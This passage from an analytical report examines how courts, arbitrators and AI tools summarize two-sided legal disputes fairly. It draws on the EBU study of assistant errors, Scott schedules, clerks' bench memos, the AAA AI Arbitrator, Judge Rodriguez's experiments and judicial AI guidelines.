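The headline figure of 45% is weak evidence about summaries of lawsuits, because much of it comes from Gemini's poor sourcing. Gemini often claimed to draw on a broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. The assistants also had to find their own material on the web, whereas someone who uses a model to summarize a dispute gives it the record.

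The figures for opinion and context are more relevant. Significant problems with opinion presented as fact appeared in 6% of responses, or 24% when minor problems are included. For missing context, the figures were 14% and 45%. Copilot had the most trouble with context, which Swedish television's journalists attributed to its short responses. This fits the argument that shortening a text risks losing answers and qualifications, though the assistants differed in much more than length.

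Some of the errors closely resemble those that would harm a party to a lawsuit. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot presented the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had rejected it. This is like writing "the owner ordered deeper foundations" without adding "the builder says". ChatGPT attributed an opinion about a minerals deal to Volodymyr Zelensky, although its source correctly attributed it to his economy minister. And when Czech Radio asked what China exports, Copilot cited an article based on a debate between two opposing views and reported only one of them.

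Missing context could also make a correct number misleading. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. The answer made a finding of 86% look like 11%. A faithfulness check that only searches the source for "219" and "25" would miss the problem, because both numbers appear there.

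### How far to trust the professionals

The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and for opinion given as fact it ranged from 1% to 17%. The assistants may do worse in some languages, but the EBU says differences in how journalists applied the scale probably also contributed to the variation. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers to the shared questions, in its own language. Having two broadcasters rate the same answers would show how much of the variation comes from the raters.

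The quality checks may also have missed some omissions. Project teams checked that the evidence supported every problem a journalist had marked as significant. This removes false alarms, but it doesn't catch missing viewpoints that the journalist didn't notice.

The journalists weren't complete outsiders either, because they worked for the broadcasters whose reporting the assistants were using. Those broadcasters want regulators to act against AI companies that misrepresent their work. If the hostile media effect applies here, a journalist might be quick to see distortion in an answer that cites their employer, and hiding the assistant's name wouldn't prevent this. Still, many of the errors, such as naming a dead pope as the current one, don't depend on anyone's point of view.

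Only the BBC took part in both rounds, and its results improved. Between December 2024 and the early summer of 2025, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Missing context fell from 22% to 13%, and opinion given as fact from 12% to 3%. The improvement is more impressive because the second round used free versions of the assistants, while the first mostly used paid ones. But the organizers had to choose the questions earlier in the second round, so fewer of them concerned developing stories, which are hard for assistants.

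The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures in July 2026, so a newer round had probably not come out by then. During the study, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, so the error rates are out of date, but the criteria would still work. For a lawsuit, raters would need a narrower question about context, namely whether each claim in the summary appears with the other party's answer.

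### Whether readers notice, and whether it matters

Ordinary readers are unlikely to check answers as these journalists did, some of whom reported that a single answer could take several hours. According to BBC research that the EBU cites, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links. A judge has more reason to check a summary than someone reading the news, but also turns to one because the record is long.

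It is harder to say how much a slanted summary changes what people decide. Alessa and colleagues found that about a fifth of summaries changed the overall sentiment of their source, but they measured only the texts and assumed that such changes affect readers. They rely on psychological experiments in which people chose differently when the same options were worded differently. They also cite research in which altered headlines influenced group decisions, and work in which experts accepted a model's suggestions with little revision. This evidence makes an effect on judges plausible but does not measure its size in a lawsuit.

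In the Habermas Machine experiments, Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within each group by subtracting the smaller camp's share from the larger one's, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. This score rose by about eight points on average after a session with the machine. In a separate experiment, people read and rated each other's opinions without a group statement, and their agreement did not change. Reading and commenting on a text that combined several opinions thus seems to have influenced people more than reading the opinions themselves.

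Views also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but the researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused this. People who read more statements leaning towards the majority's side did not move further in that direction. The researchers got a similar result with a representative sample of 200 people, whose support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%. But they didn't assign slanted and balanced statements at random, so they could have missed a modest effect. The participants had also just written down their own opinions on familiar political questions. A judge who has never heard of the builder or the owner has no such opinion and may be easier to influence.

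A UCLA project addresses the question more directly. Its researchers are examining how AI summaries change the political lean, framing and facts of news about Israel and Palestine, and are using surveys to find out whether this alters readers' perceptions of antisemitism and Islamophobia. The project description gives its aims and methods but no results. Because its subject is close to that of the Beirut study, the researchers will have to separate the effects of a summary from readers' existing beliefs.

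A similar experiment on the building dispute would need three groups of readers with no connection to either party. One group would read all 8,000 words, another a summary with all ten of the owner's answers, and the third a summary of the same length with four of them missing. Each reader would then decide how much of the money the owner owes. Comparing the two summary groups would show whether omitting the answers increases that amount. The group that read the full record is needed because even the complete summary might lead people to award the builder more than they would after reading everything.

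## How lawyers and arbitrators produce neutral summaries

Courts and arbitrators mostly summarize long disputes without relying on one perfectly neutral writer. Sometimes opposing lawyers have to agree on the wording, and sometimes each side fills in its own part of a table. When one person writes the summary alone, the judge can usually still consult the filings.

### Statements that both sides sign

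Before the UK Supreme Court hears an appeal, the parties give it a joint statement of the facts and issues. Under the court's *Practice Directions*, lawyers for the appealing party write the first draft, every opponent has to agree to the contents, and lawyers for all sides sign. The statement may not contain arguments, and the parties must make clear which points are in dispute. The court made the ban on argument explicit in its *Revised Practice Directions* (2016) after court users raised the point, so some lawyers had presumably been including arguments.

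Agreement is easier at that stage because a lower court has usually decided the facts. Judges in the Technology and Construction Court, which hears building disputes, need a summary much earlier. Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Technology and Construction Court Guide* (2026), the claimant circulates a draft list of the key issues once the defendant has filed a defence. The list should be "a succinct neutral document" that starts with what the parties agree on and then identifies the main disagreements. The defendant proposes changes to the same document, so the judge gets one list. Parties who argue unnecessarily over its exact wording may have to pay for the time they waste.

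For the building dispute, the list might begin with two agreed facts: the builder dug the foundations deeper than planned, and the owner changed the locks on 14 June. It would then include, as open questions, whether the owner ordered the deeper foundations and whether the new locks kept out a builder who was willing to return. This protects the owner because the builder's allegation about the foundations appears as a question, and her admission about the locks doesn't read like a confession when the question of what it proves follows directly.

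But neither question mentions her email or the crew's three-week absence. A list of issues records what the parties disagree about and leaves out most of their reasons, so a judge who read only the list would know which questions to decide but have little basis for deciding them. The guide therefore specifies that the list does not replace the filings.

Lawyers can show a disagreement openly as a partial remedy for vague wording that both sides can sign. When the parties can't settle the text of a court order, for example, under the guide one of them submits the agreed parts together with the rival wordings. A summarizer could likewise print both versions of a contested sentence, such as the one on how the foundations came to be deeper.

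No study seems to have measured whether agreed statements are more accurate or balanced than statements by a single writer, so the case for them rests on professional experience. Arbitration, in which the parties have a private tribunal decide their dispute instead of a court, provides some evidence of how much practitioners value agreed statements when they have a choice. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which administers arbitrations, long required a document called the Terms of Reference. Cleary Gottlieb's *ICC Releases Revised Arbitration Rules, Effective June 1, 2026* describes it as a summary of each party's claims, the issues to decide and other key details.

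The document is now optional. According to the ICC (2026), tribunals and parties had increasingly avoided detailed lists of issues early in a case. In more than 1,000 expedited cases, where the document was already optional, fewer than 25 tribunals drew one up. Arbitrators under a six-month deadline evidently didn't think it was worth the effort, though these figures don't show whether their decisions were worse without it.

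### One row for each claim

If a dispute consists of many separate items, such as a long list of alleged defects, the judge may order a Scott schedule. This is a table in which the claimant states its case item by item and the defendant answers in the columns alongside. In the simplest version, as the Irish legal site Decisis describes it, there are six columns, and the last is for the judge. The three exchanges from the building dispute would look like this:

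| Item | Builder's claim | Builder's figure | Owner's response | Owner's figure | For the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He finished the extension in May, so the last instalment is due. | $30,000 | Denied. Two windows and part of the roof are missing. | Nothing until the work is finished | |
| 2 | She asked him on site to dig deeper foundations. | $12,000 | Denied. In an email that same week, he called the deeper digging a correction of his own measuring mistake. | Nothing | |
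| 3 | She changed the locks on 14 June and kept him from returning to fix small defects. | None | Admits changing the locks. His crew had already stayed away for three weeks and rain was coming in, so the locks did not shut out a willing builder. | None | |

Each answer is in the same row as the claim it responds to, so rebuttal retention is 3 out of 3. The third row has room for both the owner's admission and her undercutting answer.

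The table also makes it easier to spot some of the omissions that model judges tend to miss in prose. Any reader would notice an empty cell under "Owner's response", and even a simple program could find it.

A filled-in cell can still be uninformative, since the owner could write "Denied" three times. To prevent this, the guide calls for responses that are as detailed as possible and requires each party to support its entries with a statement of truth, a formal declaration that it believes they are true. A bare denial is also unacceptable in an ordinary defence, except in unusual circumstances.

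The six columns leave no room for the builder to reply, for example, that the owner had asked his crew to stay away. Judges can choose the column headings, so they could easily add a column for replies. Anyone who copied the simplest version unchanged would give the defendant the last word on every item.

### What the schedule costs

A schedule keeps answers beside their claims but does not shorten them. The three rows above contain just over 100 words, so ten similar rows would contain about 350. A dispute over a builder's final account can have far more than ten items. Under the guide, judges and parties should first consider whether a schedule will save time and money, because it may only repeat earlier schedules, filings or expert reports.

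The claimant usually fills in the first columns, so the result also depends on how the claimant divides the dispute into items. The builder could split the foundations into digging, concrete, soil removal and machine hire, at $3,000 each. The owner's email answers all four claims, so she has to repeat it three times or write "see item 2" for the other three. If a summarizer later shortens the table and drops item 2, those three claims will appear to have no real answer.

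A schedule works worst for a party whose case depends on how the facts fit together. The owner might argue that the builder ran out of money in May, stopped work, and invented his other complaints to hide it. The unfinished roof, the absent crew and the demand for extra payment may look suspicious only when considered together. In the table, they appear as answers to different claims, and no row addresses why the crew left. A short paragraph from each party above the table would let her explain the connection.

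English family courts have had the same problem, but there it hurt the accuser. They have used Scott schedules for allegations of domestic abuse, with one row per incident. In *Re H-N and Others* (2021), some parties told the Court of Appeal that selecting and reducing the allegations gave a "false portrayal of the couple's relationship". The law firm Wilson LLP explains in its summary of the case that a judge who sees five isolated incidents may fail to recognize a pattern of controlling behaviour. The Court of Appeal saw the force of the criticism, but only set out the alternatives the parties had suggested. The barrister Sarah Phillimore considers the tension between patterns and separate incidents unresolved in *Guidance from the Court of Appeal about domestic abuse cases*. A schedule therefore puts whichever side relies on the overall pattern at a disadvantage, whether that is the accuser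 or the accused.

Construction lawyers generally think better of the format. Manly (2011), in *The use of Scott Schedules in technology, engineering and construction litigation*, noted that courts had used it in complex building disputes for more than 90 years and argued that it makes cases fairer, faster and cheaper. This long use suggests judges find it helpful. But nobody seems to have compared similar cases with and without a schedule, so its effect on cost or accuracy is still a matter of professional opinion.

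### Each party's position in an award

An award is the arbitrators' written decision, and much of it is summary. *Drafting Arbitral Awards Part I* (2021), published by the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body, lists an award's essential parts, including a summary of the issues and of each party's position, followed by the arbitrators' analysis and findings. By convention, arbitrators attribute everything in the summary ("the claimant submits", "the respondent denies") and keep "the tribunal finds" for the analysis and findings, so that readers can tell allegations from findings.

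The order of the material matters too. CIArb's guidance allows arbitrators to write a continuous narrative or to go issue by issue, grouping the evidence and arguments on each. Going issue by issue keeps each claim close to its answer, much as a Scott schedule does. If the arbitrators instead set out the builder's whole case and then the owner's, her email may come several pages after the claim it answers.

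CIArb recommends asking the parties for a list of issues, preferably an agreed one, or letting them comment on a list the arbitrators have written. It also advises arbitrators to start summarizing the parties' positions early and update the summary as the case develops. This saves time, but the first draft will mostly reflect the claimant's filing, and an arbitrator who updates it carelessly may fit the defence into an outline that the claimant's lawyers effectively wrote.

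According to the ICC's *Note to Parties and Arbitral Tribunals* (2026), before the parties receive an award, a staff lawyer who has followed the case reviews the draft, then a senior official does, and then a committee of the ICC's court, usually with three members. This court supervises arbitrations but does not decide the disputes itself. The ICC's non-binding *Award Checklist* reminds arbitrators to deal with all the issues and claims, to compare them with the Terms of Reference, and to decide nothing else. The Terms of Reference are now optional, so arbitrators may not have them to compare the award with.

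Of the 415 draft awards these reviewers approved in 2009, they accepted only 33 without comment and asked the arbitrators to look again at some part of the other 382 (92%), according to Disputing's *International Arbitration*. A second reader finds things to question even in the work of experienced professionals. The figure does not measure how often an argument was missing, because some of the comments concerned minor formalities.

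Arbitrators are also under growing pressure to be brief. In expedited cases, the ICC wants them to limit the factual and procedural sections of an award to what is strictly necessary for understanding it. Unless the parties opt out, the expedited procedure covers disputes of up to $4 million under arbitration agreements made since June 2026. A newer three-month procedure, which applies only if the parties choose it, lets them agree to an award without reasons. The parties get a decision sooner but have less text to help them judge whether the arbitrator understood their case.

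### When an ignored argument can undo an award

A party usually can't overturn an award just because the arbitrators were wrong, but it may be able to object that they did not hear its case. Courts in more than 150 jurisdictions enforce awards made abroad under a treaty, the New York Convention of 1958. According to a guide for judges from the ICCA, an international arbitration council, a court can refuse enforcement only on seven grounds, and the party that objects has to prove one of them. One ground, in Article V(1)(b), is that the party was unable to present its case.

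A party can also ask a court in the place of arbitration to set the award aside under national law. In England, section 68 of the Arbitration Act 1996 allows a challenge if the tribunal failed to deal with all the issues put to it and this caused substantial injustice.

When an award leaves something out, the strength of a challenge depends largely on whether the omission was an issue or only an argument. Suppose the arbitrators in the building dispute ordered the owner to pay $12,000 for the foundations. If she had argued that the contract required written orders for extra work, and the award did not address this, she would have a serious ground for a challenge, because that defence could have defeated the claim by itself. Her challenge would be much weaker if the award only failed to mention the email, because the email is evidence on an issue the arbitrators did decide, and courts generally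 accept that arbitrators can consider evidence without writing about it.

Requiring arbitrators to mention every argument would also be impractical, because one finding often makes others irrelevant. If an arbitrator finds that the contract required written orders and the builder had none, she doesn't need to decide what the owner told him on site. Courts also don't want losing parties to reopen a case by searching the award for points it doesn't mention. CIArb therefore recommends that arbitrators concisely give only the necessary reasons, while still showing that they fully considered each party's submissions. Repeating every argument would be weak evidence of this, since an arbitrator can copy out an argument without thinking about it.

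If arbitrators fail to decide an issue, they may be able to make an additional award, or a court may send the issue back to them. Leaving a piece of evidence out of the award would not normally qualify for either remedy. The law therefore protects the owner much better against an undecided issue than against an incomplete summary, and an award that omits her email can still be safe from challenge.

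### Memos by law clerks

American appeal judges often prepare for a hearing with a bench memo written by a law clerk. Georgetown Law's *The Bench Memorandum* (2018) describes it as an objective review of both sides, unlike a lawyer's brief, which argues for one. A standard memo has six parts, according to Georgetown Law's *The Appellate Court Bench Memorandum* (2019): the issues, the history of the case, the facts, the standard of review (how far to defer to the lower court), an analysis and recommendations.

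The person who summarizes both sides therefore also recommends who should win. A clerk who has already decided which side should win may unintentionally explain that side's arguments more fully. The parties normally never see the memo, so they can't correct it as they could an agreed statement. At best, they may guess from a judge's questions at the hearing that the memo left out a point. The code of conduct in the Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* tells court staff not to let family, social or other relationships influence their work, but a clerk can follow that rule and still leave out an argument.

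At the US Supreme Court, clerks also write memos on petitions, which are requests from losing parties for the Court to take their case. Miller (2014) explains in *Law Clerks and Their Influence at the US Supreme Court* that, since 1972, most of the justices have pooled their clerks for this work. One clerk reads all the documents on a petition and writes one memo for all the justices in the pool. When a justice stays out of the pool, as Samuel Alito had when Miller wrote, at least one other clerk reads the documents too. The lawyer Mark Herrmann has proposed a similar safeguard for federal appeals courts, in which each judge's staff would write its own memo instead of relying on a single shared one. No one seems to have tested his proposal.

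Clerks were accused of slant as early as 1957, when William Rehnquist, a former clerk who later became chief justice, wrote that liberal clerks were improperly guiding the justices' decisions, especially on petitions. Alexander Bickel, another former clerk, disputed this. Since then, researchers have mostly studied how much influence clerks have. Miller describes a survey by Artemus Ward and David Weiden of more than 160 former clerks. Of those who responded, 38% thought they had changed their justice's mind about whether to take a case, 32% about the content of an opinion, and only 4% about who should win. These are the clerks' own impressions, and many others refused to take part.

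Votes are hard to interpret as evidence of clerks' influence, because the Court refuses nearly all petitions. *Seasonal Affective Disorder*, a study of clerks' recommendations, cites earlier work in which clerks and justices agreed on more than 98% of petitions. But if the Court took 80 out of 8,000, a clerk who recommended refusing every one would agree with it 99% of the time.

*Legal Rasputins?* (2019) used a better method, estimating clerks' politics from their political donations and using the timing of hiring to separate the clerks' effect from the justices' own views. It found that clerks had a modest influence on votes overall, but a substantial one in high-profile, legally significant and close cases. *US Supreme Court Law Clerks as Information Sources* (Kromphardt, 2015) found evidence that conservative clerks could influence the direction of votes, but no similar evidence for liberal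 clerks. This differs from Rehnquist's complaint, though he was writing about a different period.

None of this shows whether the memos summarize both sides fairly. A clerk can persuade a justice with a balanced memo, and a slanted one may have no effect on a justice who has read the briefs. *Advice from the Bench (Memo)*, by Johnson, Stras and Black, does use actual memos that clerks wrote for Justice Harry Blackmun, but it studies the clerks' influence on oral arguments. Researchers could match the same memos with both parties' briefs and measure rebuttal retention. Until someone does this, nobody can say whether a model is better or worse at the task than a clerk.

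### The syllabus of a court opinion

The US Supreme Court usually publishes a short summary, called a syllabus, at the front of an opinion. The Court's Reporter of Decisions writes it, and it carries a notice that it is not part of the opinion. Lawyers can use it to quickly learn what a case is about, but they must rely on the opinion itself for what the Court decided.

A mistake in the syllabus therefore can't change the law, though it can still mislead someone who reads only the syllabus. The notice cites *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), in which the Court refused to treat the reporter's summary of an earlier case as its own words. The Court added that the summary was a misinterpretation of that decision's scope.

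## AI summaries in courts and arbitration: pilots, rules and a failed award

The builder and the owner could already have an AI system summarize their dispute and draft the decision. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that administers private arbitrations in the United States, opened the AI Arbitrator. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service was at first limited to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without hearing witnesses. The association trained the system on its own past construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled.

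In April 2026 the law firm Dechert wrote that the American Arbitration Association still planned to extend its AI arbitrator to other kinds of dispute. The association now offers it for commercial cases as well, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page. Both parties must agree to use it; otherwise the case goes to ordinary arbitration.

### From the filings to the award

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the builder would pay $2,500 and briefly describe the dispute, and the owner would have ten business days to agree to the process and respond. Each would then file a statement with evidence and legal authority, the builder first. The builder may reply to the owner's statement. She may answer that reply only if she has brought her own claim, which costs another $2,500, and her answer may address only that claim. So the builder usually argues last,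 and a fair summary would have to cover his claim, her answer and his reply.

The system then produces several texts in turn.

| AI output | Who can review it |
|---|---|
| Summaries of each party's claims, exhibits and legal authority | The party that filed them |
| Summaries of the case, both positions and the key issues, with a timeline | Both parties, who can comment for the arbitrator |
| Summaries of the key issues for the decision | The arbitrator, who can edit them |
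| Analysis of the key issues | The arbitrator only |
| Draft award | The arbitrator only |

A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and signs the final award. The association stresses on its website that the system does not decide cases on its own. But under the rules, both parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator make "a preliminary decision", which the human then reviews, revises as needed and finalizes.

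The early steps suit the owner well because she knows better than anyone that her email matters. She can best check whether the summary of her exhibits mentions it and explains what it proves. If the joint summary of the case then omits the email, she can tell the arbitrator, which is a check that few law clerks' memos get.

But a party who can edit the summary of its own filing may also use the edits to argue its case. The builder, for example, could delete "the builder says" from his claim about the foundations so that the claim reads as fact. Somebody still has to put each claim next to the other side's answer and decide how much weight the answer deserves.

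Here the system does that in the analysis of the key issues, which the parties never see. If the email appears in every summary the owner has approved but not in the analysis of who ordered the foundations, only the arbitrator can catch the omission before the award. The draft award gives only brief reasoning, so the final version may not reveal the omission either. Once the award is out, the arbitrator can correct clerical, typographical and calculation errors but can't revisit the decision. A party may ask for copies of the case documents on the platform, but the association decides which of them are confidential.

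Arbitrators don't normally circulate drafts, and a party who read a tentative decision against her would want to argue the whole case again. The association could avoid most of that trouble by showing the parties a list of the claims, answers and exhibits that the analysis relies on, without its conclusions. The owner would then see at once whether the email was on the list.

### Time, cost and accuracy

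By the association's own figures, its process is 20% to 25% faster and saves 35% to 45% of the cost in suitable cases. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figure for speed and a saving of "35% or greater" on 13 October 2025, three weeks before the launch, and attributed both to early testing. The current page calls its figures early results. Neither page gives the number of cases behind the figures or describes the arbitrations used for comparison, so they may be weak evidence of how the service has performed since real parties began using it.

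Neither page gives accuracy figures. The rules don't set an accuracy standard or require the American Arbitration Association to report how often parties correct the summaries or arbitrators change the drafts. The association does check its system, and its *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* describes the system's performance as continuously monitored, but outsiders can't judge the system from that alone. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know, for each case, whether the human arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI's decision.

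Even those numbers would be hard to interpret. If parties rarely corrected their summaries, the summaries might be good, or the parties might have clicked through them. If arbitrators approved 95% of drafts unchanged, the drafts might be sound, or the arbitrators might trust them too much. A more informative test would give some arbitrators only the filings and others the filings and the draft, then compare their decisions. For summaries, the most useful record would separate corrections of false statements from requests to restore omitted material, and note which party made each request. The association presumably holds much of this material already, because the parties' comments pass through its platform.

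Mondaq's legal commentary *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* doubts that arbitrators can check the output effectively and still save the time the tool is meant to save. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments. An arbitrator could read all 8,000 words of a record like the builder's and owner's in well under an hour and wouldn't need the summary. In a commercial case with several hundred pages of contracts and correspondence, the arbitrator would have more reason to rely on the summary but less time to check it.

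### Learned Hand in Michigan and California

Litigants in court have no say in whether a judge uses AI, unlike parties who choose the AI Arbitrator. The company Learned Hand sells courts a system it describes as a law clerk for law clerks. In a press release, Learned Hand (2025) announced a contract with the Michigan Supreme Court for judges and their staff to use the system. In an earlier pilot, users compared its output with the court's own work in past cases, but the announcement does not include the results.

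Los Angeles County's Superior Court began its own pilot in February 2026. According to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026), the tool can draft orders and research memos using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Judges have mostly used it in civil cases. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement to test it, and the court's staff lawyers use it mainly to draft memos that help judges reach decisions. Documents the reporters obtained point to possible uses in criminal cases too.

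The product is therefore broader than a summarizer. But a memo on a contested motion usually has to set out each side's arguments before making a recommendation, so it contains a summary of the dispute, as a clerk's bench memo does.

Learned Hand's main safeguard is to show each statement next to its source so that court staff can check it. This is a good way to find invented cases and false statements about the record, but a poor way to find omissions, because an answer missing from the memo has no link to check. Someone who checked every link in a memo on the building dispute could confirm that the builder claims $12,000, that he says the owner ordered the digging and that she denies it, without ever seeing the email. Comparing new memos with old ones, as the Michigan users did, could reveal missing arguments, but only if the court's own staff had included those arguments in the old memos.

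The company says it tests for bias and accuracy, but by the end of May 2026 it had not published the results. CalMatters warned readers in its headline that they wouldn't know whether the tool was looking at their case. A litigant who doesn't know about a memo can't ask for it to be corrected. An older practice offers a partial remedy. Many California trial judges publish a tentative ruling before a hearing, and the lawyers then argue about it. If an AI draft shaped the tentative ruling and left out the owner's email, her lawyer could say so in court the next day. This works only when the omission shows in the ruling, and only for parties who have a lawyer or know how to read a ruling themselves.

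### A judge's trial on a voting-rights case

The most detailed public account of these tools on a real two-sided record is *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025), in which Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, describes experiments with the record of *La Union Del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*. In that case, advocacy groups, voters and an election official challenged about two dozen provisions of a 2021 Texas election law. The trial involved roughly 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. By a common estimate, an experienced lawyer or paralegal summarizes about 25 pages of testimony an hour, so a full set of summaries would have taken some 200 hours, and the judge's own staff worked more slowly.

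He uploaded the testimony, exhibits, briefs and his earlier orders to Merlin, a search tool for lawyers. When a user asks a question, Merlin looks for the most relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with links to the sources. The links make the answer easy to check, but the search can miss rebuttals, because a passage that defeats a claim may share few words with the question.

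In one comparison, an intern and Merlin each described curbside voting, in which people who can't easily enter a polling place vote outside it. The intern used one witness's testimony from a single day, while Merlin could search everything and took seconds. Rodriguez found the intern's version more focused and Merlin's more general. The two versions, which he prints, also differ in the facts they include. The intern reported that the whole process can take more than 45 minutes and that a private helper has to sign an oath. Merlin's answer was more than twice as long but included neither fact, although both were in the transcript. It did include statements that all election workers in one county had training in curbside voting and that the method's security "is considered to be on par" with voting indoors. The statement about security came from one witness's deposition, but only the citation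 shows this.

In a voting-rights case, a 45-minute wait is probably the more important fact. The example shows that a summary can contain both kinds of error described earlier, an omission and a lost attribution, even when every sentence has a source. One example can't show that the tool favoured the state, and the intern had a narrower task.

Rodriguez then asked for a legal opinion on one restriction, which limited paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots. This was a harder task, and he ran it only after publishing his own ruling. He doesn't use AI to draft orders. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used a form of stepwise summarization, first writing 1,685 summaries of the uploaded material and then a 12-page answer based on them. Only two or three pages were relevant. The rest covered other parts of the law and parties the court had already dismissed from the case.

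The plaintiffs wanted the court to review the restriction under strict scrutiny, a demanding test that few laws survive, and the defendants wanted a more lenient test. The answer applied strict scrutiny, and Rodriguez suspects that it did so simply because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. This bears directly on the standard of proportion because, if he is right, the owner's longer filing could help her in the same way.

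His suspicion is reasonable but untested. He had applied strict scrutiny himself, so the model may have reached the same answer for a good reason. It would be simple to repeat the experiment with some of the plaintiffs' briefs removed, so that both sides have filed the same amount, and see whether the standard changes. The model is also two years old, and the tool now uses newer ones.

For the next attempt, Rodriguez wrote a much more specific prompt and asked only for facts. The 10-page result impressed him. It named organizations that had cancelled events or cut back their canvassing, and quoted officials who couldn't say exactly what the law prohibited. But his prompt had largely determined which facts would appear. He had asked for examples of witnesses' confusion about the restriction and for conclusions "showing how" it had limited the plaintiffs' speech. None of the prompt's five headings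 covered the state's reasons for the restriction or evidence that canvassers had carried on as before. Rodriguez acknowledges that he had to build some judgments and assumptions into the prompt.

That is a sensible way to collect citations once the judge has reached a conclusion. If the judge is still undecided, the same prompt would produce a one-sided summary that looks thorough, much as a request about "the unfinished extension" would favour the owner. Asking a second question from the other party's point of view would take a few more seconds.

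### What judges may ask a model to do

The rules for judges so far mainly concern who decides the case. Torys' *Is AI judging me?* explains that English guidance from December 2023 accepted that AI can help with summarizing but did not recommend it for legal research or analysis. The English judiciary has since revised the guidance, and *Judicial AI Guidance Update Shows Caution Still Prevails* (Savill, Vandercruyssen and Evans, 2025) describes the revision as another cautious step.

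In September 2026, the judges who head Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts signed common guidelines for judges' use of generative AI. This came a few months after the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judgment cited cases that didn't exist. *Quebec courts announce common guidelines for judges’ use of generative AI* (Carolino, 2026) lists the courts' aims, which include keeping the human element in judging and helping the public understand how judges might use the technology.

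Quebec's guidelines allow judges to use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, and to find information within specified sources. Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) reports that they also allow summaries that are strictly descriptive. A model may restate what was said, by whom and in what order, because a reader can check all of this against the source. Only the judge may decide what is relevant, decisive or credible. The guidelines also forbid any use of AI that has the effect of "interpreting the relevance of facts", as quoted in CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

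Other conditions make even a descriptive summary of a live dispute difficult. Judges may not give a model confidential information or their notes on a current case. They may give it documents from the parties only after someone has verified the contents, because the documents might contain hidden instructions that distort the output. This risk is real, and few other rules for judges seem to address it. But the guidelines don't explain what verification involves, and they recommend not using AI at all in case of doubt. The four courts also had no approved secure tool when they adopted the guidelines.

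Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make legal rules easier to use, agrees that only humans should judge. But he thinks the limit on summaries is unworkable, because a summary that makes no judgment about what matters loses what he sees as AI's main strength, pointing out inconsistencies. He also asks what is left for a judge to summarize once notes, filings and confidential information are off limits.

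The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, has become more welcoming of judges' use of AI. *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts*, whose first edition was prepared by Felsky and Eltis (2024), opens by ruling out any delegation of judicial decisions. Eleven courts told Canadian Lawyer in a spring 2026 survey that the council's principles shaped how their judges approached generative AI. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the first edition aimed to raise awareness of risks while encouraging judges to explore safe uses, but that the second, of October 2026, actively encourages them to use AI within the principles of their office. The second edition's appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses.

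The council says judges will not usually have to tell the parties when they use an AI tool, just as they don't have to when they use a law clerk, a researcher or translation software. The court itself has to be open about which tools it uses, what they do and how it supervises them. A litigant could therefore find out that the court has a summarizing tool, but not that a judge had used it on her case. Parties to an AI Arbitrator case know more than this, while litigants in Los Angeles will know slightly less, going by CalMatters' headline.

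### Clerical help or part of judging

People who regard summarizing as clerical help note that judges have relied on clerks' memos for generations without showing them to the parties. The memos don't bind anyone, and the filings remain available. An AI summary with a source link for every sentence may be easier to check than a clerk's memo, and it costs so little that a judge can ask for another from a different angle. Rodriguez adds that keeping AI out of the courts won't protect litigants from careless judges, who could just as easily copy from the winning side's brief. He would let individual judges decide whether to use AI.

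The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* draws a similar distinction. It argues that a good arbitrator "does not simply summarize what each side said" but also evaluates the arguments and applies the law. On this view, summarizing comes before judgment and a machine can safely do it.

The opposite view is that writing a summary much shorter than its source already requires judging relevance. The Quebec guidelines permit summaries but reserve that judgment for the judge. To cut the 8,000 words of the building dispute to 400, a summarizer has to drop 95% of them, and choosing which ones requires some idea of what matters. Only something close to a full restatement, or a bare list of who filed what on which date, would avoid this.

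Some of the worst cases also meet the conditions for a descriptive summary. For example, a sentence that reports the owner's admission about the locks but omits her explanation is attributed, easy to verify and free of interpretation.

Some selection seems unavoidable, but a judge can do much of it by listing the ten claims and asking the model what each party says about each, with paragraph numbers. The model can still omit a reason within an answer, but the judge would notice if a whole exchange were missing. This is close to the permitted task of finding information in specified sources, and it resembles the tables that lawyers fill in for building disputes. The AI Arbitrator instead gives part of the selection to the parties, by letting them correct the system's account of their filings. Either method seems better than asking for "a neutral summary" and hoping that the model includes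 what the judge would consider relevant.

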